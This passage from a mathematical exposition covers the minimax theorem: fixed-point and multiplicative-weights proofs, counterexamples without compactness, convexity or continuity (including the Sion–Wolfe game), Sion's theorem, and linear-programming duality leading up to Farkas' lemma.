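For the closed graph, suppose that p′₁, p′₂, … are best replies to q₁, q₂, …, that the p′ₖ approach p′ and that the qₖ approach q. For any row strategy r and every k,

p′ₖᵀGqₖ ≥ rᵀGqₖ.

Expected payoff is continuous, so the inequality still holds in the limit, which gives p′ᵀGq ≥ rᵀGq. So p′ is a best reply to q, and the same reasoning applies to the column player.

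Kakutani's theorem therefore gives a pair (p, q) in F(p, q), which means that each strategy is a best reply to the other. This pair is an equilibrium, and a zero-sum game with an equilibrium has a value.

In the game G, let s be the probability of row 1 and t the probability of column 1. The row player's best reply is row 2 if t is below 3/8 and row 1 if t is above 3/8. The column player's best reply is column 1 if s is below 1/2 and column 2 if s is above 1/2. At t = 3/8 every mixture is a best reply for the row player, and at s = 1/2 every mixture is a best reply for the column player. Plotted in a square with sides s and t, these replies form two step-shaped lines that cross once, at s = 1/2 and t = 3/8. The crossing lies on the vertical part of one step and the horizontal part of the other. If each player had to choose a single pure reply when tied, those parts would disappear and the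 lines would no longer meet. Nash therefore needed a theorem about mappings to sets.

These checks require only that each player has finitely many pure strategies and an expected payoff that is linear in their own probabilities and continuous in everyone's. They don't use the fact that one player's gain is the other's loss. The same argument works for five players whose interests partly coincide, with S now a product of five simplices. Loomis's induction and the elimination proof are less flexible, because each works with a single matrix whose entries one player wants to raise and the other to lower.

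The fixed-point proof does not show how to find the equilibrium, because repeatedly replacing a pair of strategies by its best replies does not always lead to one. In G, players who do this from pure strategies cycle through the four entries forever.

A second mapping, which Nash introduced in 1951, avoids the sets and lets him use Brouwer's theorem. It increases each pure strategy's probability by the amount that strategy would earn above the player's current mixture, or by 0 if it would earn less. It then divides each player's probabilities by their new total so that they add up to 1 again. In G, this mapping sends p = (2/5, 3/5) to (2/7, 5/7) and q = (1/4, 3/4) to (17/32, 15/32). It leaves a pair of mixtures unchanged only if neither player can gain by switching to a pure strategy, which means the pair is an equilibrium. Brouwer's theorem guarantees only that such a pair exists.

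A proof of Brouwer's theorem makes it easier to see what is missing. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (Lyu and Li, 2026) contains the whole route to Nash's theorem in 4,768 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Let f be a continuous mapping of a simplex into itself. For a whole number l, we mark every point of the simplex whose coordinates are multiples of 1/l. For any point x, the coordinates of x and of f(x) both add up to 1, so f cannot lower all of them. We label each marked point with one coordinate that f does not lower there.

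Herbert Scarf's combinatorial theorem then yields a small cluster of marked points in which every coordinate is either the label of some point or close to 0 at every point in the cluster. Its proof counts such clusters and shows that the number is odd, so at least one exists. The clusters shrink as l grows. If we choose one point from a cluster at each l, some subsequence of these points converges to a limit z by compactness, and we can choose the subsequence so that the set of labels stays the same. By continuity, f does not lower any of the labelled coordinates at z. The other coordinates of z are 0, so the labelled ones add up to 1. Since the coordinates of f(z) also add up to 1, f cannot raise any coordinate, and f(z) = z.

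The compactness step guarantees that a convergent subsequence exists but gives no rule for picking it. Each cluster can also be hard to find. For a two-player game with five pure strategies per player, Lyu and Li's construction uses a simplex with ten coordinates, and a grid in steps of 1/100 on that simplex has about 4.3 trillion points.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, asked whether this reliance on Brouwer's theorem is inherent or a fast method might avoid it. For general two-player games, finding an equilibrium turned out to be as hard as finding Brouwer fixed points, a level of difficulty known as PPAD-complete. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) lists zero-sum games among the few classes that do have fast methods.

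The minimax theorem can be proved without fixed points, even for zero-sum games with infinitely many strategies. In *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem*, Calder (2025) simplifies an argument that Hukukane Nikaidô published in 1959. One player chooses x to make the payoff f(x, y) large, and the other chooses y to make it small. Both choose from compact convex sets, and f is continuous, concave in x and convex in y. A pair (x, y) is an equilibrium exactly when the difference f(x′, y) − f(x, y′) is not positive for any alternative choices x′ and y′. To measure how far a pair is from equilibrium, Calder replaces negative differences with 0, squares the rest, and integrates over all x′ and y′.

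This measure has a minimum by compactness, and the proof shows that the minimum is 0. A small move from the minimising pair towards any other pair cannot reduce the measure. Because f is concave in x and convex in y, this gives an upper bound on the minimum for each other pair. Calder then averages these bounds over all pairs, with weights that depend on the positive differences. The terms on the right cancel two at a time, since swapping the two pairs in a difference reverses its sign. The minimum is therefore at most 0, and it must be exactly 0 because an integral of squares can't be negative.

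### Learning from repeated play

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, proved the theorem by having the players repeat the game many times. The row player uses the method of multiplicative weights, which doesn't require her to know the matrix in advance. She starts with equal weights on all rows. In each round she plays a mixed strategy that gives each row a probability proportional to its weight, and then learns what each row would have earned against the column player's choice. She multiplies each row's weight by a factor that is larger the better the row would have done, and uses the new weights in the next round.

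Her regret is the difference between what the best single row would have earned against the column player's actual choices over all rounds and what she earned. The proof depends on her average regret per round shrinking towards 0, however the column player behaves. *Playing games with the exponentially weighted forecaster* (Koehler, 2026) gives a short derivation of this in terms of losses, which carries over to payoffs as follows.

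Suppose there are m rows and T rounds, and rescale the payoffs so that they lie between 0 and 1. When a row would have earned g in a round, multiply its weight by e^(ηg), where η is a small positive number. The total weight starts at m. In each round it grows by a factor equal to the average of e^(ηg) under her current probabilities. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, limits this growth: for any random quantity X between 0 and 1, the logarithm of the average of e^(ηX) is at most η times the average of X, plus η²/8. The average of g is her expected payoff in that round. Let P be her total expected payoff over all rounds. Adding up the T inequalities gives

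ln(final total weight) − ln m ≤ ηP + η²T/8.

Let B be the total that the best single row would have earned. That row's weight alone is e^(ηB) at the end, so the final total weight is at least e^(ηB). Substituting this and dividing by η gives

B − P ≤ (ln m)/η + ηT/8.

A large η makes the first term small and the second large. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln m / T), which makes the two terms equal, and the regret is then at most √(T ln m / 2). Dividing by T and undoing the rescaling, we find that her average regret per round is at most

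δ = R √(ln m / (2T)),

where R is the difference between the largest and the smallest entry of the matrix.

Suppose the column player answers each of the row player's mixed strategies with the column that minimizes her expected payoff. Let p̄ be the average of her strategies over all T rounds and q̄ the average of his. We can relate the payoff that p̄ guarantees her to the most she can expect against q̄ by comparing each with the average payoff per round.

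Against any fixed column, p̄ earns the average of what her strategies earn against that column in the separate rounds. In each round this is at least what she actually received, because he chose the cheapest column. So the guarantee of p̄ is at least her average payoff. The best single row, for its part, would have averaged exactly the ceiling of q̄ against his choices, and by the regret bound her average payoff is at most δ below that. Therefore

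u ≥ guarantee of p̄ ≥ average payoff ≥ ceiling of q̄ − δ ≥ w − δ.

The gap w − u is at most δ for every number of rounds T. This gap doesn't depend on T, and we can make δ as close to 0 as we like by choosing T large enough, so w ≤ u.

For the game G there are two rows and the payoffs range from −2 to 3, so R = 5. After 1,000 rounds,

δ = 5 √(0.693 / 2000) ≈ 0.093.

It takes about 87,000 rounds to bring the bound down to 0.01, because a tenfold improvement requires a hundred times as many rounds.

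We can also follow the play itself. With T = 1,000, the best η is about 0.0745. When the column player is indifferent, let him choose column 1. The first eight rounds are then:

| Round | Probability of row 1 | Column player's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | Column 1 |
| 2 | 0.519 | Column 2 |
| 3 | 0.507 | Column 2 |
| 4 | 0.496 | Column 1 |
| 5 | 0.515 | Column 2 |
| 6 | 0.504 | Column 2 |
| 7 | 0.493 | Column 1 |
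| 8 | 0.511 | Column 2 |

After round 8 the two weights are equal again and the cycle repeats. In every cycle he plays column 1 three times and column 2 five times, so his average over the 1,000 rounds is exactly his optimal strategy, (3/8, 5/8). Her average probability of row 1 is about 0.506, which guarantees her 0.483. The gap of 0.017 is well within the bound of 0.093. Only the averages come close to an equilibrium, since he plays a single column in each round and her probabilities keep oscillating.

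Multiplicative weights is not the only rule that works. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the same proof for any rule whose average regret tends to 0. In *Online Learning* (2019) both players use such a rule, and the gap between the guarantee of p̄ and the ceiling of q̄ is then exactly the sum of their average regrets. The players can also converge faster if both follow a rule designed for the purpose. With the method in *Let's be Honest* (2018), the payoff of the average strategies differs from the value by at most

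(20 + ln m + ln n) × (largest absolute entry) / (T − 2),

where n is the number of columns. For G this is about 0.0006 after 100,000 rounds, compared with a bound of 0.009 for plain multiplicative weights against a harsh opponent. After 100 rounds it is the weaker of the two, because of the constant 20.

Besides the new proof, Freund and Schapire were interested in cases where a player doesn't know the matrix, the matrix is too large for linear programming, or the opponent is weak. The learning rule can exploit a weak opponent. If the column player always chose column 1 of G, the row player's weights would shift towards row 1, and she would average at least 2.9 per round over 1,000 rounds, compared with the 1/2 that her optimal strategy earns.

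The regret bound proves that the two values are equal, but it does not by itself give a strategy that attains them. Loomis's first step shows that one exists, because a continuous guarantee on a compact simplex has a maximum. Alternatively, the averages p̄ have a convergent subsequence, again because the simplex is compact, and its limit is such a strategy.

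## What do compactness and convexity contribute, and what breaks without them?

The minimax theorem says that in a finite zero-sum game, the max-min and min-max values are equal and each player has a mixed strategy that attains them. The equality depends on convexity, and the existence of those strategies depends on compactness together with continuity. A game with infinitely many strategies, or with limits on how the players may mix, can lack one of these properties, and then one or both conclusions can fail. In such games, the max-min value is the least upper bound of the row player's guarantees, and the min-max value is the greatest lower bound of the column player's ceilings.

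### Best strategies and equal values

Suppose the row player chooses p from a compact set and her payoff against each fixed q is continuous in p. For any number r, the strategies that earn at least r against a particular q form a closed set. The set of strategies that guarantee at least r is the intersection of these sets over all q, so it is closed too. It is nonempty for every r below the max-min value u, and it shrinks as r rises towards u. Nested nonempty closed subsets of a compact set always have a point in common, so some strategy guarantees every r below u and therefore guarantees u.

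Frenk and Kassay (2006), in *On Noncooperative Games, Minimax Theorems and Equilibrium Problems*, give this argument for a payoff that is only semicontinuous. The row player's payoff is upper semicontinuous if, for every r, her strategies that earn at least r against a fixed q form a closed set. The payoff can then jump up at a limit point but not down. The column player needs the reverse condition, lower semicontinuity. The argument doesn't use convexity, and because it applies to one player at a time, it cannot show that the two values are equal.

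Frenk and Kassay prove the equality differently, for games in which the row player has m rows and the column player has any set of columns, even an infinite one. Each mixture of finitely many columns corresponds to a point whose m coordinates are the rows' payoffs against that mixture. These points form a convex set C, because blending two mixtures blends their points in the same proportions.

Suppose the max-min value were smaller than the min-max value, and pick a number β between them. No point of C has all its coordinates at or below β, because the column player could then hold the row player to β, which is less than the min-max value. So C does not meet the corner region of points whose coordinates are all at most β. Both sets are convex, so a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates them. This boundary assigns a weight to each coordinate, and the weights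 are nonnegative because the corner region extends without end in every negative direction. Scaled to add up to 1, they are a mixed strategy that earns the row player at least β against every column. But β is more than she can guarantee, so the two values must be equal.

In the running game G, with rows (3, −1) and (−2, 2), a column player who chooses column 1 with probability t produces the point (4t − 1, 2 − 4t). These points form the segment from (−1, 2) to (3, −2). The coordinates of each point add up to 1, so the corner region contains none of them if β is below 1/2. The separating line gives each coordinate the weight 1/2, and these weights are the row player's optimal strategy.

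Abraham Wald first proved this theorem in 1945. It assumes nothing about the column player's set or the continuity of the payoff, so it does not guarantee that he has a best strategy.

Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, gives an example in which the values are equal but one player cannot attain them. Each player names a positive integer, and the row player wins 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise. If the column player mixes evenly over the numbers from 1 to n, the row player wins with probability at most 1/n. Since n can be arbitrarily large, both values are 0. But no mixed strategy of the column player holds the row player to exactly 0, because each one gives some integer a positive probability, and the row player can name that integer.

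### Without convexity

Suppose that in G each player may mix only in multiples of 1/3.

| Probability of row 1 or column 1 | Row player's guarantee | Column player's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 5/3 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |

Each set of strategies is finite and therefore compact, so both players have a best strategy. The row player can guarantee herself 0 and the column player can limit her to 2/3, but these two values are not equal.

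The separation argument fails here because the column player's four strategies correspond to the points (−1, 2), (1/3, 2/3), (5/3, −2/3) and (3, −2), which do not form a convex set. None of these points lies in the corner region for β = 0.6, where both coordinates are at most 0.6. But no line separates them from that region, because the segment between the second and third points passes through it, for instance at (1/2, 1/2). Even if the row player could mix freely, she could guarantee only 1/2 against these four strategies.

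The gap narrows as the grid becomes finer. With multiples of 1/100, the row player can guarantee 1/2 and the column player can hold her to 0.52. With multiples of 1/8 there is no gap, because that grid contains both optimal strategies. Randomising over the permitted mixtures also closes the gap. A row player who tosses a coin to decide whether to play row 1 with probability 1/3 or 2/3 plays it half the time overall.

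The maximin and minimax values can differ even if only one player's strategy set is not convex. In an example from Calder, the row player chooses either −1 or 1, the column player chooses any number from −1 to 1, and the row player's payoff is the product. If the row player chooses first, the column player can choose the negative of her number and limit her payoff to −1. If the column player chooses first, he chooses 0 and her payoff is 0.

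Even with compact, convex strategy sets and a continuous payoff, a game may have no equilibrium if the payoff has the wrong shape. In Frenk and Kassay's example, the row player chooses a and the column player chooses b, both from 0 to 1, and he pays her (a − b)². If she commits first, he can match her number, so she can guarantee only 0. If he commits first, his best choice is 1/2, and she gets 1/4 by choosing 0 or 1. The payoff is U-shaped in a, so a compromise between two good choices can be worse for her than either.

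Mixed strategies remove this problem. If the row player tosses a fair coin to choose between 0 and 1, she expects (b² + (1 − b)²)/2, which is at least 1/4 for every b, and the game now has value 1/4. The expected payoff is linear in each player's own probabilities, however irregular the payoff is, so a matrix game needs no condition on its entries.

### Without compactness

Wald also gave an example of a game without a value. Each player names a positive integer, and the player with the larger number wins 1 from the other. Equal numbers are a draw. If the rules cap the numbers at N, a player who names N never loses, so both naming N is an equilibrium and the value is 0. As N grows, the equilibrium choice grows without bound, so it does not converge to any integer.

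Without the cap, the max-min value is −1 and the min-max value is 1, even if the players mix. The probabilities in any mixed strategy of the row player add up to 1, so for every ε > 0 there is a number t such that she names t or more with probability less than ε. If the column player names t, he wins with probability more than 1 − ε, and her expected payoff is below −1 + 2ε. For example, if she names 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, he wins with probability 1,023/1,024 by naming 11. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no strategy guarantees her more than −1. By symmetry, no strategy of his can hold her below 1. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (2021) contains the same argument for a version that scores only wins and losses.

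The mixed strategies in this game still form a convex set, and the expected payoff is still linear in each player's probabilities, but the set is not compact. In the sequence of strategies where a player names 1 for certain, then 2, then 3, and so on, the probability of any particular integer is eventually 0. The only possible limit gives every integer probability 0, which is not a mixed strategy because the probabilities must sum to 1.

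Adding the missing limit, ∞, gives the game a value. If both players may name ∞, which beats every integer and draws with itself, then both naming it is an equilibrium and the value is 0. If only the column player may name it, he can always win, and the value is −1.

In a win-lose game, every outcome is a win for one player and a loss for the other. A subgame is what remains when each player keeps only some of the pure strategies. Holzman shows that a win-lose game and all its subgames have equal max-min and min-max values exactly when no subgame is a copy of the larger-integer game, with ties awarded to one of the players. Hanneke, Livni and Moran had already proved this under the extra condition that there is a limit to the size of any set of columns on which the rows produce every possible pattern of wins and losses. Holzman's theorem also covers the number-matching game above. Each row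 of that game contains a single win, while the rows of a larger-integer game contain more and more wins, so no subgame can be a copy of the larger-integer game.

### Without continuity

In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game without a value in which both players choose from the compact interval [0, 1]. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) reviews it. The row player chooses x and the column player chooses y. The row player wins 1 from the column player if x > y or y > x + 1/2, and loses 1 to the column player if x < y < x + 1/2. The game is a draw if y = x or y = x + 1/2.

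This game can be read as a contest over two battlefields. Each player has one unit of force. The row player sends x to the first field, the column player sends y, and each sends the rest to the second field, where the column player already has half a unit. The row player wins if she takes either field.

She can guarantee 1/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability:

| Column player's choice | x = 0 | x = 1/2 | x = 1 | Average |
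|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0 < y < 1/2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| y = 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 < y < 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| y = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

She cannot guarantee more than 1/3. Let a be the probability that she chooses a number below 1/2. If he chooses 1, she wins only with those numbers, so she gets at most a. He can also choose a number just below 1/2, close enough that she almost never chooses a number between it and 1/2. He then beats nearly all her numbers below 1/2 and loses to the rest, which gives her about 1 − 2a. The smaller of a and 1 − 2a is never more than 1/3.

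The column player can hold her expected payoff to 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. He can do no better, because she can answer any mixed strategy of his with 0, with 1, or with a number so close below 1/2 that his choice almost never lies between the two. The average of her expected payoffs from these three replies, with weights 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7, is at least 3/7 minus an error she can make as small as she likes. So at least one of the replies earns her about 3/7 or more.

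The max-min value is therefore 1/3 and the min-max value is 3/7. Each player wants to be closer to 1/2 from below than the other, and whoever knows the other's probabilities can always get closer.

The payoff at the two boundaries, y = x and y = x + 1/2, lies between the payoffs on either side, so it is neither upper semicontinuous in the row player's choice nor lower semicontinuous in the column player's. The game has a value if either player wins all ties. If the row player wins them, she can choose 1 and always win, so the value is 1. If the column player wins them, the value is 0. She guarantees at least 0 by tossing a coin between 0 and 1, and he holds her to 0 by tossing one between 1/2 and 1.

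Aspect and Ewerhart investigated whether finite versions of the game could show what it is worth. They let the players choose only multiples of 1/n, so the minimax theorem guarantees a value for each n. The value is 2/5 for every even n from 4 upwards and 3/7 for every odd n from 5 upwards. For even n, the row player's optimal strategy is to choose 0, the grid point just below 1/2, and 1, with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. On finer grids the middle point approaches 1/2. But if she moves it to exactly 1/2, her guarantee in the original game is only 1/5, because the payoff is discontinuous there and the column player can choose 1.

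When n is odd, no pair of grid points satisfies y = x + 1/2. Aspect and Ewerhart tried three ways of restoring ties along that boundary, which gave values of 1/3, 2/5 and 1/2. The value 1/2 lies outside the range from 1/3 to 3/7 because the boundary moves down slightly, which favours the row player. In the infinite game, too, replacing the 1/2 in x + 1/2 with a slightly smaller number gives a value of 1/2, and a slightly larger number gives 1/3. The game has no value only when the number is exactly 1/2.

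### Sion's theorem

A year after this counterexample, Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved a theorem that covers most of the games above that have a value. The row player chooses x from a set X, the column player chooses y from a set Y, and f(x, y) is her payoff. The max-min and min-max values are equal if

- X and Y are convex and compact,
- for each fixed y, f is upper semicontinuous in x, and the choices of x that earn at least any given amount form a convex set (f is quasi-concave in x),
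- for each fixed x, f is lower semicontinuous in y, and the choices of y that cost at most any given amount form a convex set (f is quasi-convex in y).

Von Neumann used the same two conditions on the shape of f in 1928. Sion's theorem requires less continuity than von Neumann's and allows X and Y to be infinite-dimensional. A matrix game satisfies all the hypotheses if x and y are the players' mixed strategies.

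Sion then showed that compactness on one side is enough. Suppose only X is compact and a number c lies strictly between the two values. For every x, the column player has a reply that holds the row player below c. Each reply works against an open set of her choices, because f is upper semicontinuous in x, and these sets cover X. Since X is compact, finitely many of them cover it, so the column player needs only finitely many replies to hold her below c whatever x she chooses.

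Suppose the column player keeps only these replies and their mixtures, which form a compact convex set. The row player still cannot guarantee more than c. The lowest ceiling the column player can put on the row player's payoff is still above c, because losing options cannot lower it. Both strategy sets in the reduced game are compact, but its two values differ, which contradicts the theorem for two compact sets.

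Compactness on one side guarantees a best strategy only for that side. The other player may have none. For example, a player who names a positive whole number n and pays 1/n can always pay less by naming a larger number. Sometimes the payoff limits the useful strategies to a bounded set. Calder proves a version of the minimax theorem in which y may be any vector and the payoff is quadratic in y. For the payoff y²/2 − xy with x between −1 and 1, the column player's best reply to x is y = x, so he never needs a y outside that range. Calder shows that such a bound always exists in this setting, then applies the theorem for compact sets.

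At least one player's set must be compact. The larger-integer game meets the other hypotheses when x and y are the players' mixed strategies, but the theorem's conclusion fails for it. A linear program can also be seen as a game in which neither player's set is bounded.

Semicontinuity matters even at a single point. In an example of Sion's, the row player chooses x and the column player chooses y, both from 0 to 1. The row player gets 0 if x < 1/2 and y = 0, or if x ≥ 1/2 and y = 1, and she gets 1 otherwise. If the column player knows x, he can hold her to 0, and if she knows y, she can get 1, so the maximin value is 0 and the minimax value is 1. The only hypothesis that fails is upper semicontinuity in x when y = 1, because she then gets 1 exactly when x < 1/2, and that set of x excludes its endpoint 1/2. If we change the payoff at x = 1/2, y = 1 from 0 to 1, she can get 1 against every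 y by choosing x = 1/2, and both values become 1.

When players mix over an infinite set, it also matters which mixtures they may use. Mertens (1983), in *The Minmax Theorem for U.S.C.-L.S.C. Payoff Functions*, quotes an example by Harold Kuhn. The row player picks a number x from 0 to 1, and the column player picks a continuous function φ with values from 0 to 1 and an average of 1/2. The row player receives φ(x). If she draws x uniformly from the interval, she gets 1/2 on average, and he can keep her from getting more by choosing the constant function 1/2. But if she may mix only finitely many numbers, he can choose a function that is 0 at all of them, so she can guarantee herself only 0.

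In this example, her strategy set is compact and his is not. Mertens proves that if both sets are compact, the payoff has the semicontinuity that Sion requires, and it is bounded from above or from below, then each player can get as close to the value as they like by mixing finitely many pure strategies.

### Finite games over the rational numbers

The finite theorem does not need compactness. Brooks and Reny (2023), in *A canonical game—75 years in the making*, note that the minimax theorem holds in every ordered field, citing a 1960 work by David Gale. An ordered field is a number system with the four arithmetic operations and an order compatible with them, such as the real or rational numbers. Brooks and Reny therefore avoid limits in their own proofs, because a bounded sequence of rational numbers need not have a subsequence with a rational limit.

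The set of mixed strategies with rational probabilities is not compact. The strategies (7/10, 3/10), (707/1000, 293/1000), (7071/10000, 2929/10000) and so on approach the strategy that plays row 1 with probability 1/√2, which is irrational, so no subsequence has a limit in the set. A continuous function on such a set may have no largest value, so the proof that begins by choosing a best strategy fails at its first step.

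Voorneveld's elimination proof works because a finite game produces finitely many linear inequalities. With two rows, the row player's guarantee is the lowest of finitely many straight lines, one for each column. It reaches its maximum where two lines cross or at an end point. Lines with rational coefficients cross at rational points.

With infinitely many columns this reasoning fails. Suppose the row player chooses row 1 with probability s. For each rational number r below 1/√2, the column player has a column that pays the row player s − r, and for each rational r above 1/√2, one that pays her r − s. Every entry of this infinite matrix is rational. For a given s, the row player guarantees −|s − 1/√2|, so she can guarantee 0 by choosing s = 1/√2. If her probabilities must be rational, she can get as close to 0 as she likes but cannot reach it. Holzman describes an infinite win-lose game in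 which one player also has a single optimal mixed strategy, and some of its probabilities are irrational.

The inequalities must also allow equality. Suppose the players of Karlin and Peres's matrix, with rows (2, 3) and (1, 0), had to give every pure strategy a positive probability. The column player's best strategy, choosing column 1 for certain, would no longer be allowed. He could hold the row player to any number above 2 but not to 2.

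Above all, the strategy sets must be bounded. If we subtract 1 from every entry of G, the rows become (2, −2) and (−3, 1), and the value falls from 1/2 to −1/2. The column player's optimal strategy is still (3/8, 5/8), which holds both rows to −1/2. If his weights no longer have to add up to 1, he can multiply both by any positive number k and hold both rows to −k/2, so he can push her payoff as low as he likes. Elimination would then leave no lower bound on v, over the rationals or the reals.

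Dimou (2023), in *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs*, finds a similar dependence on boundedness in a much larger class of games. The players choose points from slices of convex cones. A convex cone is a convex set that contains every positive multiple of each of its points. The simplex, for example, is the slice of the cone of nonnegative vectors where the entries sum to 1. If each player's slice meets every ray of its cone exactly once, as the simplex does, the slices are compact in the spaces Dimou considers, and any game whose payoff is linear in each player's choice has a value and optimal strategies. For more general slices, Dimou has to assume that two optimisation problems associated with the game have the same optimal value.

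Linear programs have no such built-in bound. Brooks and Reny point out that the solutions of a linear program may form an unbounded set, so turning the program into a game first requires restricting the search to a bounded region.

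## When does a linear program have no solution?

A linear program maximizes a linear objective over all x ≥ 0 that satisfy Ax ≤ b. Its dual finds the smallest upper bound bᵀy on that objective that follows from a weighted combination of the constraints. Either program has no solution if it is infeasible or unbounded. If one has no solution, neither does the other, so we classify them as a pair.

### Weak duality

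Weak duality, the inequality cᵀx ≤ bᵀy for feasible x and y, also follows from the identity

bᵀy − cᵀx = yᵀ(b − Ax) + (Aᵀy − c)ᵀx,

which holds because the two terms with A cancel when we multiply out the right side. Feasibility makes all the lists on the right nonnegative, so both products are at least 0.

The identity also explains the size of the gap. The vector b − Ax lists how much of each limit the plan leaves unused, and Aᵀy − c lists how far the blend exceeds each of the objective's coefficients. In the first section's example, we maximised x₁ + x₂, and the weights (0, 1/5, 1/5) proved a bound of 5. The corner (9/7, 16/7) leaves 50/7 of the third limit unused, and that limit has weight 1/5. The blend matches the objective exactly, so the gap is 50/7 × 1/5 = 10/7, which is the difference between the bound of 5 and the corner's score of 25/7. At (3, 2) the plan uses up both limits with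 positive weight, so the gap is 0.

The value of any feasible y is an upper bound on the value of every feasible plan, so a program whose dual is feasible cannot be unbounded. Likewise, the value of any feasible plan is a lower bound on the value of the dual. If a feasible plan and a feasible y have equal values, both are therefore optimal.

### One example of each case

The first three examples have one variable and one limit each.

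A linear program and its dual can both have optimal solutions. For example, the dual of maximising x subject to x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0 is minimising y subject to y ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0. The optimal solutions are x = 1 and y = 1, and both programs have value 1.

A linear program can be unbounded and have an infeasible dual. An example is to maximise x subject to −x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0. Every nonnegative x satisfies both constraints, so x can grow without limit. The dual is to minimise y subject to −y ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0, which is infeasible because no nonnegative number is at most −1. This means that no nonnegative multiple of the constraint −x ≤ 1 gives an upper bound on x.

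**Infeasible, with an unbounded dual.** The problem of maximising x subject to x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 0 is infeasible, because no x satisfies both constraints. The dual is to minimise −y subject to y ≥ 1, and its value falls without limit as y grows. Each feasible y gives an upper bound of −y on x. Because the primal constraints contradict each other, they imply every upper bound, including x ≤ −1,000.

**Both infeasible.** *CSC 445/545 Notes 3.1* gives the example

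maximise 2x₁ − x₂ subject to x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, −x₁ + x₂ ≤ −2 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

A linear program and its dual can both have no feasible solution. One example is to maximise 2x₁ − x₂ subject to x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, −x₁ + x₂ ≤ −2 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0. The second constraint requires x₁ − x₂ to be at least 2, but the first caps it at 1. The dual is to minimise y₁ − 2y₂ subject to y₁ − y₂ ≥ 2, −y₁ + y₂ ≥ −1 and y₁, y₂ ≥ 0. It is also infeasible, because its constraints require y₁ − y₂ to be at least 2 and at most 1.

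*IEOR 240 LP Theory Notes* (Adler, 2021) contains an even smaller example. In the notation used here, the primal is to maximise x subject to 0·x ≤ −1, and the dual is to minimise −y subject to 0·y ≥ 1.

In the two-variable example, the −2 in the second limit makes the program infeasible, and the 2 in the objective makes the dual infeasible. If we change either number or both, we get the other three cases:

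| | Second limit: −x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1 | Second limit: −x₁ + x₂ ≤ −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise x₁ − x₂ | Both solvable, value 1 | Infeasible, dual unbounded |
| Maximise 2x₁ − x₂ | Unbounded, dual infeasible | Both infeasible |

The limits b appear only in the dual's objective, so they don't affect whether the dual is feasible, and the objective c doesn't affect whether the program itself is feasible. With A fixed, we can therefore make either program infeasible without changing the other's constraints.

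### Why a bounded program has a best plan

An optimisation problem can have a bounded objective and no best solution. If we minimise 1/x over all x ≥ 1, the values come as close to 0 as we like, but no x gives 0. Strict inequalities can have the same effect, since there is no smallest x with x > 0. Iancu (2025) explains in *Linear Optimization Duality* that this is why the constraints of a linear program always allow equality.

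A linear program has an optimal plan if it has a feasible plan and its objective is bounded. Von Stengel proves this by reducing the search to finitely many candidates, the basic feasible solutions. To define them, we write the limits as equations, Ax + s = b, where the nonnegative list s contains the unused amounts. Each unknown, whether from x or from s, multiplies one column of coefficients. A feasible solution is basic if the columns of its positive unknowns are linearly independent, meaning that the only way to combine them into a column of zeros is to give each one the coefficient 0. The equations then determine the positive unknowns uniquely, so each set of columns yields at most one basic feasible solution, and there are finitely many sets.

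Suppose a feasible solution is not basic. Then some coefficients z, not all 0, combine the columns in use into a column of zeros. We can add any multiple of z to the solution and the equations will still hold. We choose the sign of z so that moving along it does not lower the objective. If the objective stays constant along z, we choose the sign so that at least one unknown shrinks.

Then we move. If no unknown shrinks, the objective must be rising, and we can keep moving forever, so the program is unbounded. Otherwise we stop when the first unknown reaches 0. The new solution is at least as good as the old one and has fewer positive unknowns. After finitely many moves we reach a basic feasible solution.

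So if the objective is bounded, for every plan there is a basic feasible solution that is at least as good. There are finitely many basic feasible solutions, so the best of them is at least as good as every plan.

The example from the first section has three limits and two variables, so it has five unknowns. Starting from the plan (1, 1), which reaches none of the limits, we can raise x₁ until we reach the third limit, at (11/4, 1). Then we move along that limit until we reach the second, at (3, 2). The objective rises from 2 to 15/4 to 5. The basic solutions are the points where two of the five boundary lines cross. Of these ten points, only the five corners of the polygon are feasible. The objective is 0, 1, 25/7, 5 and 5/2 at these corners, so 5 is the maximum.

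Checking every basic solution is impractical because a program with 25 variables and 25 limits can have about 126 trillion of them.

The argument relies on a linear objective changing at a constant rate along a straight line, so along an endless feasible line it either never improves or improves without limit. A nonlinear function such as 1/x can keep decreasing as x grows through positive values, but ever more slowly, so that it never reaches 0.

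A linear program with an unbounded feasible region still has an optimal solution if the objective is bounded above on that region. In an example of von Stengel's, we maximise x₂ subject to x₂ ≤ 1, with x₁ and x₂ nonnegative. Every plan (x₁, 1) with x₁ ≥ 0 is optimal, and (0, 1) is the basic optimal solution. But if we add εx₁ to the objective for any ε > 0, the program becomes unbounded.

### Farkas' lemma

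A single feasible plan proves that a program is feasible, but it is less obvious how to prove infeasibility, since nobody can try every plan. Gyula Farkas, a professor of theoretical physics at Kolozsvár in Hungary, published the answer in 1901. According to Murty, in *IOE 611 Lecture slides*, Farkas was studying mechanical equilibrium under inequality constraints, a problem that Fourier had posed in 1798.

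Farkas' lemma states that for any A and b, exactly one of the following is true:

- some x ≥ 0 satisfies Ax ≤ b,
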